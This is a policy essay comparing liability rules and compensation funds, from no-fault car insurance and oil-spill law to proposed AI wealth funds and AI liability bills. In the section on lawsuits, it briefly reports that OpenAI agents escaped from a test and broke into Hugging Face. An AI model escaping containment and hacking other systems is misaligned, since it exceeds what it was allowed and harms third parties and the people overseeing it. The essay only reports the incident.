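Landes also found a smaller increase in deaths where a few insurers dominated the market. Under no-fault, a careless driver costs other drivers' insurers money. When there are only a few large insurers, they can more easily cooperate to charge that driver a higher premium, which restores some of the incentive to drive carefully that the law took away.

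*The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) used data from every state for 1968 to 1994 and allowed for the possibility that states adopted no-fault because of their accident rates, which would distort a simple comparison. According to Ghazal (2008), in *Three Essays on Insurance*, no-fault states had 13% to 14% more deaths than they would have had with ordinary lawsuits, or about 7% more when the researchers measured each law by the share of claims it blocked.

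These results depend heavily on statistical adjustments. In an earlier version of the study, which covered 1982 to 1994, the raw death rate was about 15% lower in no-fault states. States that kept lawsuits had more speeding, more drinking, more driving on dangerous rural roads and weaker emergency services. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers estimated that no-fault raised the death rate by 5.5% to 9.9%, according to Knowledge at Wharton. They suggested keeping no-fault but charging bad drivers much higher premiums.

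Most no-fault states also made insurance compulsory when they adopted no-fault, which could itself affect how people drive. *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2003) separates the two changes by comparing no-fault states with states that required insurance but still allowed lawsuits, using data from 1970 to 1998. No-fault was associated with about 6% more traffic deaths. An increase of that size across the whole country would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year, although only about a third of the states had such laws.

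Their study also found that insurance itself created moral hazard. When compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by one percentage point, road deaths rose by about 2%, apparently because newly insured drivers took less care.

Evidence from other countries is consistent with this. Ghazal reviews two studies of Quebec, which ended all lawsuits over road injuries in 1978. One found 9.6% more fatal accidents and the other 7% more deaths. A study of New Zealand found a 16% increase. Quebec also moved injury cover into a public scheme that charged careful and careless drivers the same, so its results combine the effects of a liability shield and a flat levy.

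Ghazal compared seven Canadian provinces and found that fatal accidents rose by about 6% in Quebec and Manitoba, where nobody can sue over a road injury, and by about 4% in Saskatchewan, which allows some lawsuits. Ghazal found no significant change in Ontario, which lets seriously injured people sue.

### Why other studies found no effect

Paul Zador and Adrian Lund reanalysed Landes's data with more years added and found no sign of an increase in deaths. They objected that Landes had left out changes in speed limits, the drinking age, motorcycle helmet laws and car design. In 2001, David Loughran of RAND, a research organisation, compared changes in accident rates in the sixteen no-fault states with changes elsewhere and found no significant difference in deaths or careless driving.

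Some of these studies may have missed a real effect because it was small. Gallo's *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident Rates* (1984) compared accident rates in the four years before and after each law took effect. The change in the 16 no-fault states differed from the change in the other 34 by only 0.7%. But Gallo calculated that the test could reliably detect only differences above about 7%, so it could easily have missed the 6% effect that Cohen and Dehejia found.

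The period a study covers also matters. States adopted no-fault in the same few years as the 1973 fuel shortage and the national 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, both of which changed how people drove. When Cohen and Dehejia looked only at the four years around each law, their estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to having less data, but it also means that their result depends on comparisons over many years, which give other differences between states more time to build up.

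Later comparisons are also difficult because the laws came to make less difference. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* found that litigation and payments for pain and suffering became more alike in the two groups of states over time. Colorado's repeal of its no-fault law in 2003 could have shown whether restoring lawsuits saves lives, but *Does It Matter Who Pays for Auto Injuries?* (Heaton and Helland, 2019) studied medical treatment, not the number of crashes. It found that the kinds of injury people suffered hardly changed.

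The most convincing evidence that the effect is real is that it grows as protection from lawsuits gets stronger. Landes found more deaths where the thresholds for suing were higher, as did Cohen and Dehejia, and the Canadian provinces show much the same pattern. Deaths probably rise by several per cent where the law blocks most lawsuits, though the studies that found no effect make the exact figure doubtful.

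The figure would not apply to companies in any case. Careless drivers risk their own lives, so they have a strong reason to take care whatever the law says. A company's managers are often far from the people it endangers, so the prospect of paying damages may account for more of its caution. But a regulator may inspect a company much more closely than the police watch any driver.

### A fund that pays first and then bills the polluter

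Congress chose a different arrangement for oil spills after the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons off Alaska in 1989. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990 made shipowners and oil companies strictly liable for cleaning up a spill and compensating people who lose property or income. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund can pay for the cleanup at once and bill the polluter afterwards.

A fisherman who cannot work because of a spill must ask the polluter for compensation first. If the polluter does not settle within 90 days, the fisherman can sue or apply to the fund. When the fund pays, it takes over the claim and seeks the money from the polluter.

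A tax on oil has supplied much of the fund's income. The rate was 5 cents a barrel in 1990 and later rose to 9 cents, which Congress authorised until the end of 2025. The tax is flat, so at 9 cents a refinery that takes in 100 million barrels a year owes $9 million, even if every barrel arrives on the safest ships available. Companies have an incentive to prevent spills because they have to pay for them, not because of the tax.

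After a spill from an offshore well, the Act makes the company pay for the whole cleanup but caps what it owes for other damages. The cap was $75 million in 1990 and had risen to about $168 million by 2023. It does not apply if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a breach of a federal safety rule caused the spill, or if the company fails to report the spill or refuses to help with the cleanup.

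Suppose a spill costs $200 million to clean up and does $500 million of other damage. A company that followed the rules owes $368 million, and the fund can pay the remaining $332 million. A company that caused the spill by breaking a safety rule owes the full $700 million. The extra $332 million is a strong reason to obey the rules. It is a much weaker reason to take precautions the rules don't require, because a company that skips one loses its cap only if a court considers the omission grossly negligent.

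For tankers, the liability cap depends on the ship's size and, since 2006, on its design. Congress set the limit for large tankers at $3,000 per ton for a single hull and $1,900 for a double hull, so owners of the more dangerous single-hulled ships had more to lose. Larger ships must also carry proof that their owners can pay up to the cap, which makes it harder for a company that couldn't pay damages to operate. The Act lets states impose their own liability for spills, including unlimited liability.

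### BP's $20 billion fund

On 20 April 2010, gas from a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. Oil flowed into the sea for 87 days. The cap on damages was still $75 million, about 0.1% of the roughly $65 billion the disaster eventually cost BP. The federal trust fund could pay at most $1 billion per spill.

Under pressure from President Barack Obama, BP agreed in June to put $20 billion into a separate trust. In October it told a federal court that it would waive the cap. The waiver reassured claimants, but BP probably gave up little, because a judge ruled in 2014 that the company had been grossly negligent, which would have removed the cap anyway.

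The lawyer Kenneth Feinberg ran the programme that handled most private claims. By early 2012 it had paid about $6.2 billion to some 220,000 people and businesses. Claimants could receive emergency and interim payments without giving up any rights. To receive a final payment, they had to sign a release promising not to sue BP or the other companies involved in the spill. Individuals who had received an emergency payment could take a quick final payment of $5,000, and businesses could take $25,000, without further proof of loss.

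Many who signed had lost their income and needed money quickly. In February 2011 the judge overseeing the lawsuits ordered BP to stop describing Feinberg as neutral or fully independent and to tell claimants they could consult a lawyer before signing. The next year BP agreed to a class settlement with no overall limit on most kinds of economic claim. Most people who had signed a final release could not join it.

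The private releases left the government free to punish BP. The Clean Water Act set a maximum penalty of $1,100 for each barrel spilled, or $4,300 in a case of gross negligence. The court found that 3.19 million barrels had entered the sea, so the finding of gross negligence raised the maximum from about $3.5 billion to $13.7 billion. BP settled for $5.5 billion, which was in addition to compensation, like the fine in Shavell's example.

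The same penalties existed before the explosion, and they did not make BP careful enough. Regulation was weak too. The agency that inspected offshore wells also collected the government's oil revenue, and a presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the agency had lacked the independence and expertise to oversee deepwater drilling. The commission recommended that the industry create a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's system of peer inspection.

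### Fewer spills, with several possible causes

According to the Coast Guard, about 8 million gallons of oil spilled into American waters in 1985 and again in 1990, followed by 2.6 million in 1995 and 1.4 million in 2000. The government estimates that the BP well later released more than 200 million gallons in one summer. The earlier decline reflects safer shipping and fewer ordinary leaks, and no one could have predicted a disaster on that scale from it.

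The tax cannot explain the decline, because Congress let it lapse at the end of 1994 and did not revive it until 2006. Strict liability may have helped, but the 1990 Act also required new tankers to have double hulls and set dates for retiring most older ones. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) found that a double hull reduced spill size by an average of 62% for tankers and 20% for barges.

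Spills have also fallen worldwide. ITOPF, an organisation that shipowners fund to advise on spills, counts about 79 tanker spills of more than seven tonnes a year in the 1970s, 36 in the 1990s and six in the 2010s. Tankers became safer even though many countries follow a treaty under which shipowners lose their liability cap only for deliberate or reckless conduct. Part of the improvement probably came from double hulls, which international rules began to require in the 1990s, and from better navigation and stricter port inspections.

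### The evidence for each safeguard

There is reasonably good evidence that people and companies take more care when they pay for their own carelessness. The motor insurance studies and Moore and Viscusi's estimate for workers' compensation both support this, though they depend on statistical comparisons that critics can dispute. Quebec provided a more direct test in 1992, when its public insurer began to charge drivers more if they had committed traffic offences. Dionne, Pinquet and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Mechanisms for Safe Driving*, found that offences then fell by about 15%.

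These results all concern events that happen often enough to measure. Nobody has measured whether linking payments to safety prevents disasters that happen once in a generation, so the argument that it does rests on theory.

The strongest single piece of evidence is for inspection. California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some businesses in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared them with similar businesses that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and their cost by 26%. Workers' compensation already protected these employers from most lawsuits by their workers, so inspections can improve safety even when employers have that protection.

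The inspectors could also order changes and impose fines. Peer inspectors in the nuclear industry have no such legal power. It is plausible but unproven that they made reactors safer.

A regulator can also have a large, measurable effect when it knows exactly what to require, as with double hulls. Regulation is less effective when only the company understands the danger or could invent a safer design, which was the dissenters' concern in *Bruesewitz*. The weak oversight of BP's well suggests that a regulator needs expertise and independence in addition to legal authority. But one disaster can't show how much difference a better agency would have made.

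Several of these arrangements make exceptions for reckless conduct, but no study has isolated the effect of those exceptions. They give a company a reason not to ignore a danger it knows about, but ordinary carelessness still costs it little. The oil law's exception for breaking a safety rule should be more effective, because a violation is usually easier to prove than recklessness, but it did not prevent the Deepwater Horizon disaster.

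The evidence is weakest for protection that a company earns by meeting conditions on paper. Nobody has shown that California's safety certificates prevented fires. Congress gave single-hulled tankers less protection by setting a higher cap on their liability, but the effect on safety is also unknown because the law was already forcing those ships out of service.

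## The funds AI companies and politicians have proposed

The funds proposed for AI would share the industry's profits with the public or help people who lose work to AI. They would receive most of their money as shares in AI companies. None of the published terms would protect an AI company from lawsuits.

Three of the plans are definite enough to compare.

| | OpenAI's reported offer | Senator Sanders's bill | Anthropic's fund |
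|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | OpenAI, and other developers if they agree | Companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales | Anthropic |
| Form of payment | 5% of the company's shares | New shares amounting to half of the company | 5% of the company's shares, and possibly more later |
| Who controls the fund | A government body | A federal commission of seven people | Anthropic |
| Who benefits | The public, perhaps through yearly payments | Everyone in the United States | Charities or groups of people that the fund selects |
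| Legal protection in return | None reported | None | None announced |
| Latest known state | Early talks, July 2026 | In a Senate committee, August 2026 | Awaiting shareholders' approval, October 2026 |

### OpenAI's paper and its 5% offer

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a paper of policy ideas, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The paper suggested a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including people with no investments, a stake in the growth AI produces, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. It also suggested a faster-acting safety net and quicker construction of the electric grid, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports.

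The paper did not commit OpenAI to pay anything. OpenAI's introduction to it, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), calls the ideas "early and exploratory" and invites others to refine or challenge them. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing researchers to receive grants. *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) treats the paper as marketing from a company preparing to go public.

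In June, President Donald Trump said he was exploring ways to give the public a stake in the leading AI companies. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the U.S. government 5% of the company and had suggested that other American developers do the same. It was unclear whether they would agree, according to *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), a Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg.

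Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a 5% stake would be worth about $42.6 billion. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) reports that executives had suggested following the model of the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The deal would probably need an act of Congress. The government already owns 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but it paid $8.9 billion for those shares.

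The sum is large for a company to give away, but each person would receive little. If the fund paid out 5% of its value annually, OpenAI's stake would provide about $2.1 billion a year, or roughly $6 per American. Neither side appears to have announced an agreement since July.

### Sanders's tax of half the company

US Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. It would require companies to hand over shares. It covers companies that develop AI, run AI data centres, or make AI chips or advanced robots.

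A company with 100 million shares would have to issue another 100 million and give them to the Treasury. The existing shareholders would keep their shares but own half as much of the company. If the company issued more shares later, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number, so the public's half would not shrink. A company such as Google, which has other large businesses, would have to separate them from its AI business within 90 days.

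A new federal commission would hold the shares, vote them and appoint as many directors to each company's board as the shares allowed. The president would nominate its seven members from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own shares in the companies. Under the bill, the commission would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and solvency.

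In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at current prices. Congress could spend 5% of that each year, or $350 billion, enough to pay everyone in the country about $1,000.

Raising that much cash every year might be difficult. The bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make the payments. If the fund relied on dividends alone, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year, because private shareholders would receive the other half. Companies spending heavily to grow may be unwilling or unable to pay that much.

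Under Sanders's bill, the public would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in the company's value, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares. Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. The bill does forbid using the fund to rescue a failing AI company.

Roll Call (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. By mid-August it had one sponsor and had not left the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's page on the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). In 2025 the Office of Senator Kelly had already published a plan for a similar fund that AI companies would pay into, arguing that they should help pay for the foundations the technology depends on.

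### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its own fund on 18 October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company will commit 5% of its shares if its stockholders approve. Its board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline.

The fund's holdings could therefore grow faster than the company. If Anthropic's value rose by half and the board added the full 2%, the fund would own 7% of the company, and its holdings would be worth slightly more than twice their original value.

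Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to charities or pay particular groups of people directly. It says that helping workers affected by AI, for example, may require bolder action than the $200 million it had already committed. The fund is not allowed to use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations.

The public would have no control over this money. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which it set up as a company rather than a charity so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic's seven co-founders are due to hold 50.1% of the votes in Anthropic, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (Ya Libnan, 2026). They could therefore have a decisive say over the fund through the parent company, unless its rules give that power to someone else.

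Three days after the announcement, Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or who would receive money from it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). The company says this fund and earlier pledges together would commit about 20% of its shares to public benefit.

### Goodwill without immunity

Sanders's bill is the only one of these plans with a full legal text, and it would not stop anyone from suing a company over an injury its product caused. One clause limits the liability of the directors whom the commission appoints. Other shareholders could not successfully challenge those directors, or a board decision, for putting public safety or another of the bill's goals ahead of profit.

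According to the Reuters story, OpenAI's offer could improve the company's relations with an administration that was becoming more active in regulating AI. In June the government had asked OpenAI to delay the wide release of a new model and had ordered restrictions that led Anthropic to suspend access to its most advanced models. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) also links the talks to rising political pressure.

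Goodwill could be worth more to OpenAI than the shares. Its other shareholders would break even on giving away 5% if better relations with the government raised the company's value by a little over 5%, from $852 billion to about $897 billion. That rise is conceivable because the government can delay the company's products. Prospect suggests that such a fund may be a way to fend off regulation, "maybe even as a bribe". No published evidence shows that OpenAI asked for any particular favour.

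A company could enforce a release or a liability cap in court, but it cannot enforce goodwill. The next president could ignore that goodwill, and it would not bind state governments or injured people. It might help a company persuade Congress to pass a liability shield, but the industry has pursued liability bills separately from these funds.

### Why the funds would not compensate victims

A compensation fund needs rules about which injuries it covers, what a claimant must prove and how much it pays. The vaccine programme has all three kinds of rule, while Sanders's bill has none and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced any. Under Sanders's plan, a person who lost a job to AI or was harmed by an AI product might receive $1,000, the same as everyone else.

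Anthropic's fund could do more for particular groups by directing large sums to them. But those groups would depend on the fund's decisions, whereas an injured worker has a legal right to workers' compensation.

The money would also fall short of replacing workers' wages if AI displaced many of them. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect. The $350 billion a year from Sanders's fund is about 3% of that.

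Paying in shares also makes these funds an unreliable source of compensation. A disaster that exposed AI companies to huge claims, or led governments to restrict their products, would lower their share prices just when victims needed help. If OpenAI caused such a disaster and lost half its value, a $42.6 billion stake would shrink to $21.3 billion. The nuclear industry's retrospective premiums are better suited to disasters because reactor owners must pay a set amount of cash after an accident.

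Owning shares in a company is also different from charging it for the damage it does. Fortune (2026) points out that the government could own part of an AI company without making it pay for the job losses its products caused. Handing over a fixed percentage of shares is a flat levy, because a careful company gives up the same percentage as a careless one.

A company that gave the public shares would still have an incentive to take care, as long as people could sue it. The precaution in the earlier model costs $30 million a year and saves $100 million in expected damages, a net gain of $70 million. The other shareholders would receive $66.5 million of that gain if the public owned 5% of the company, and $35 million if it owned half, so in either case they would still want the company to take the precaution. A liability shield could eliminate that gain.

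### How owning shares could affect regulation

The larger danger is that a government that owns shares in AI companies would have less reason to regulate them, because it would lose money whenever a court or regulator reduced the shares' value. The table uses OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion and assumes that a company's value falls by the full amount of any damages.

| Public stake | Public's loss if the company pays $10 billion in damages | Public's loss if a safety rule cuts the company's value by 10% |
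|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 5% | $0.5 billion | $4.3 billion |
| 50% | $5 billion | $42.6 billion |

In theory, these losses need not change policy, because a government that weighed everyone's interests equally would already count a rule's cost to the company, whoever owned the shares. A stake might even discourage rules that cost companies a lot and prevent little harm. But companies have always been able to tell officials what a rule would cost them, while the people the rule would protect often don't know they are in danger.

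A fund that sent everyone a yearly payment would make the cost of regulation even more visible. If a safety rule reduced the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10%, the payment would fall by about $100 a person. People would see the smaller payment but not the accident that the rule had prevented. Payments would also rise and fall for other reasons, so voters might struggle to tell whether a safety rule was to blame for a drop. Alaska's dividend, for example, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill.

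Governments have had such conflicts of interest before, as with the states that relied on tobacco payments and the agency that both inspected BP's well and collected oil revenue. Neither case involved shares, and a 5% stake may be too small to have much effect. The federal government already takes 21% of companies' taxable profits, so it loses revenue when a company earns less. Unlike a fund that owned only AI companies, it can recover some of that loss if customers spend their money in other industries, because it taxes those too.

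In *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, Abdullahi (2026) raises the conflict of interest in letting a regulator own part of a company it regulates. If OpenAI alone gave shares, officials would have a financial reason to treat it better than its competitors. If every developer gave the same percentage, officials would have less reason to favor one company, but the government would still gain from regulating the whole industry leniently.

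### Whether ownership would make AI safer

Supporters of public ownership reply that it would give the public influence over safety. When introducing the bill, Sanders said that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His bill quotes an earlier proposal from Anthropic for a sovereign wealth fund that would help to "shape the sector's behavior".

This argument has some force. Directors can learn about a product's dangers from inside the company and oppose its release, while a lawsuit for damages usually comes after an injury. Directors normally owe duties to the company and its shareholders, which could make them wary of sacrificing profit for safety, but Sanders's bill would expressly let the public's directors do so.

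With half of the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, but it could not pass a proposal of its own without at least one other vote. Shareholders do not usually vote on whether to release a product, so the commission would depend on its directors to influence those decisions, and they might hold only half the seats. Still, no other shareholder could easily overrule the public. Because the new shares would match each existing class, the bill would cut the planned 50.1% voting power of Anthropic's founders to about 25%.

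Another clause bars the commission from using its votes in ways that coordinate how competing companies behave. This could prevent it from slowing the industry as a whole. If the commission pressed every developer to delay its next model, a company could argue that it had broken this rule, but the others might move ahead if it pressed only one. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, argues that the ban would be hard to enforce and that directors with the same goals would coordinate rival companies anyway.

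The commission's members would also have to balance safety against the companies' solvency, while Congress spent the money from the shares. Members who cared strongly about safety could use their votes well, but others might see their main job as protecting the yearly payments.

The companies' own plans offer much less influence. A shareholder with 5% of the votes can rarely block anything, and reports describe OpenAI's offer as a way to share profits, not to oversee the company. Anthropic's fund would give the public no votes. Both plans would leave safety to regulators, courts and the companies themselves. OpenAI's would also give the government a financial interest in the industry's success.

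## Liability protection sought for AI, and what is offered in return

Lawsuits over harm from AI are increasing, and legislators have proposed several ways to protect developers from them. In return, companies would publish safety information or submit to outside checks. None of the proposals would require companies to pay into a fund for people who lose the right to sue.

### The lawsuits so far

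On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its complaint alleges that ChatGPT contributed to mass shootings and suicides, and that the company sold it as safe while knowing of the danger. States once made a similar accusation against cigarette makers. Florida also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. When Florida sued, OpenAI already faced more than 20 individual suits, according to The Next Web's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment are already here*. In January, Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, settled five cases over teenagers' mental health crises and suicides.

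Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, according to Tech Policy Press. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

The suits rely mostly on old legal claims, including negligent design, failure to warn, deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from claims over what their users post, may not help AI companies, because a chatbot generates the text itself. Courts have rejected the argument that a chatbot is a service and so outside product liability law.

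Plaintiffs will probably still have to prove negligence. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, thinks American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if they see AI as socially useful. Negligence is hard to prove while the industry has few settled safety practices. A court may also have to divide responsibility among the developer, the cloud provider, the business that customised the system and the user.

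Legal claims over AI agents, which act on computers with little supervision, are less developed. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that companies mostly bear no responsibility for such attacks because the federal computer crime law requires proof of an intentional break-in. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the incident, perhaps to bring claims under consumer protection or privacy law instead.

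All this gives governments some bargaining power, though less than they had over the cigarette companies, because far fewer states have sued. That could change quickly. Meta settled with most states within six months of the March 2026 jury verdicts against it.

AI companies' exposure to liability is also growing in Europe. The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A maker owes compensation if a defect injures someone, however careful the maker was. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. The 1985 directive let member states cap a maker's total liability for injuries from identical defective items, but the new one removes that option.

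### The RISE Act and professional users

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors their AI makes when professionals such as doctors, lawyers, engineers or financial advisers use it. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system and how it performed in tests, and a model specification, which sets out how the system should behave.

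The protection would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct, and the bill leaves out self-driving vehicles, according to NBC News. Lummis's office argued that current rules discourage innovation by exposing developers to unlimited legal risk.

The bill's logic is coherent. A doctor who remains liable for a patient's treatment has a reason to choose a reliable tool, and the published documents would help the doctor compare tools. Large hospitals could also demand contracts that make the developer share the cost of mistakes.

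But the patient could be left without compensation. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour and the doctor had good reason to trust it. The doctor took due care, so the patient has no negligence claim against the doctor. The bill would also bar a claim against the developer unless the developer had been reckless or worse, even if it could have prevented the error cheaply.

### Certification under California's SB 813

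California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let AI developers volunteer for checks by a private, independent body. If the body certified that a developer met a heightened standard of care in some area of risk, such as children's safety, the developer would have gained protection from some legal claims.

The bill stalled in 2025. Fathom, the AI safety nonprofit behind it, planned to bring back a revised version in 2026 with a different type of legal protection, and expected similar bills in other states, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight*. Andrew Freedman, one of Fathom's founders, said certified companies would still pose some risk, but less than the industry standard.

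SB 813 requires more than publication, because a certifier outside the company must be satisfied with what the company does. The bill's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on whether certifiers are willing to refuse certification. If developers can choose and pay their certifier, a strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one. California's wildfire certificates show that even a state agency, with no customers to lose, may seldom refuse.

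### Illinois SB 3444 and very large disasters

OpenAI has backed an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for "critical harms". These include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and a criminal or terrorist using AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing power.

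A developer would qualify for protection if it had published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The law would lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*).

Under these thresholds, a developer whose carelessness did $900 million of property damage could owe all of it, but if the damage reached $1 billion, the developer would owe nothing unless it had been reckless. Under a nuclear liability cap, by contrast, owners still pay up to the limit.

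The effect on care could be large. In the earlier example, a $30 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. If courts consider the precaution part of due care, then under ordinary negligence a developer that skips it expects to pay $200 million a year in damages, and one that takes it expects to pay nothing. Under the Illinois bill, the developer that skips it pays only if a court finds the omission reckless, meaning roughly that the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it. The precaution is then worth buying only if the company puts the chance of such a finding at 15% or more.

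The bill would protect OpenAI from liability for disasters that have not happened. It would not stop the suits that families have already filed against the company, because each concerns far fewer than 100 victims.

The bill was before the legislature when OpenAI's support for it became public in April 2026. SB 315, a separate measure that takes effect in Illinois at the beginning of 2027, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

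### Preemption in the federal bills

Congress could also protect developers by overriding state law. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

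In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million a day for breaking the safety requirements, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They would also have to undergo outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal* (2026).

An ordinary negligence suit would probably survive, because negligence law applies to everyone and does not specifically regulate AI development. A state law that made the developers of large models strictly liable would be less likely to survive. The draft could therefore leave existing claims in place while preventing states from adding stronger ones.

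Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the minimum set by current state laws into a federal maximum.

A Senate draft from March 2026, the Trump America AI Act, would preempt some state law and give developers a new duty to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), the draft would leave states considerable room to apply their general consumer protection laws.

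### The price of protection

| Proposal | Protection | What the developer must do | What stays outside the protection | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (federal) | No civil liability for errors in professional use | Publish a model card and specification | Recklessness, wilful misconduct | Introduced June 2025 |
| SB 813 (California) | Protection from some claims | Obtain certification from an independent body | Areas of risk the certificate does not cover | Stalled in 2025; revised version planned |
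| SB 3444 (Illinois) | No liability for critical harms | Publish safety and transparency reports | Intentional or reckless harm; harm below the thresholds | Before the legislature, April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (federal) | Three years' preemption of state laws on AI development | Publish a safety framework and undergo audits | State laws on use and deployment | Discussion draft, June 2026 |

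A company could meet any of these conditions for a tiny fraction of the $42.6 billion stake that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government.

Legislators would also be granting protection in exchange for something they partly have already. California and New York have passed laws that require safety and transparency reports from developers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to controls and audits. The accord is not binding, so a law that made audits compulsory would add much more than one that granted immunity for publishing reports, which the two states already require.

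### Bessent's refusal and the companies' positions

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected any such exchange at a House Financial Services Committee hearing on 15 September 2026. He told members not to give AI developers "a blank check on liability" and said that the best guarantee of safety was to hold developers responsible for what they build. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that he urged both houses of Congress not to consider a waiver.

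Bessent repeated the point on CNBC six days later. He said that a company could not warn of possible extinction and then ask the government to take over the liability, and that developers "can slow down any time they want to". He blamed OpenAI's management for the attack on Hugging Face, according to Pringle (2026).

The developers have asked for different things, although Bessent said that they were asking for a liability exemption. In an essay published days before the hearing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while the industry worked on voluntary standards. The waiver would most likely be from antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to slow down together. An antitrust waiver would not stop an injured person from suing Anthropic.

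OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill fits Bessent's description better. Spokesperson Jamie Radice said OpenAI supports "approaches like this" because they focus on reducing serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, argued against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and for a federal framework. Consistency is a reasonable aim, but it does not require immunity, since Congress could make developers fully liable under one national rule.

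### Proposals to make suing easier

In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal right to sue over defective AI. The bill would let individuals and state attorneys general bring claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

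The attack on Hugging Face drew attention to AI agents. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make developers and operators liable for hacking by their agents, with civil and criminal penalties (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

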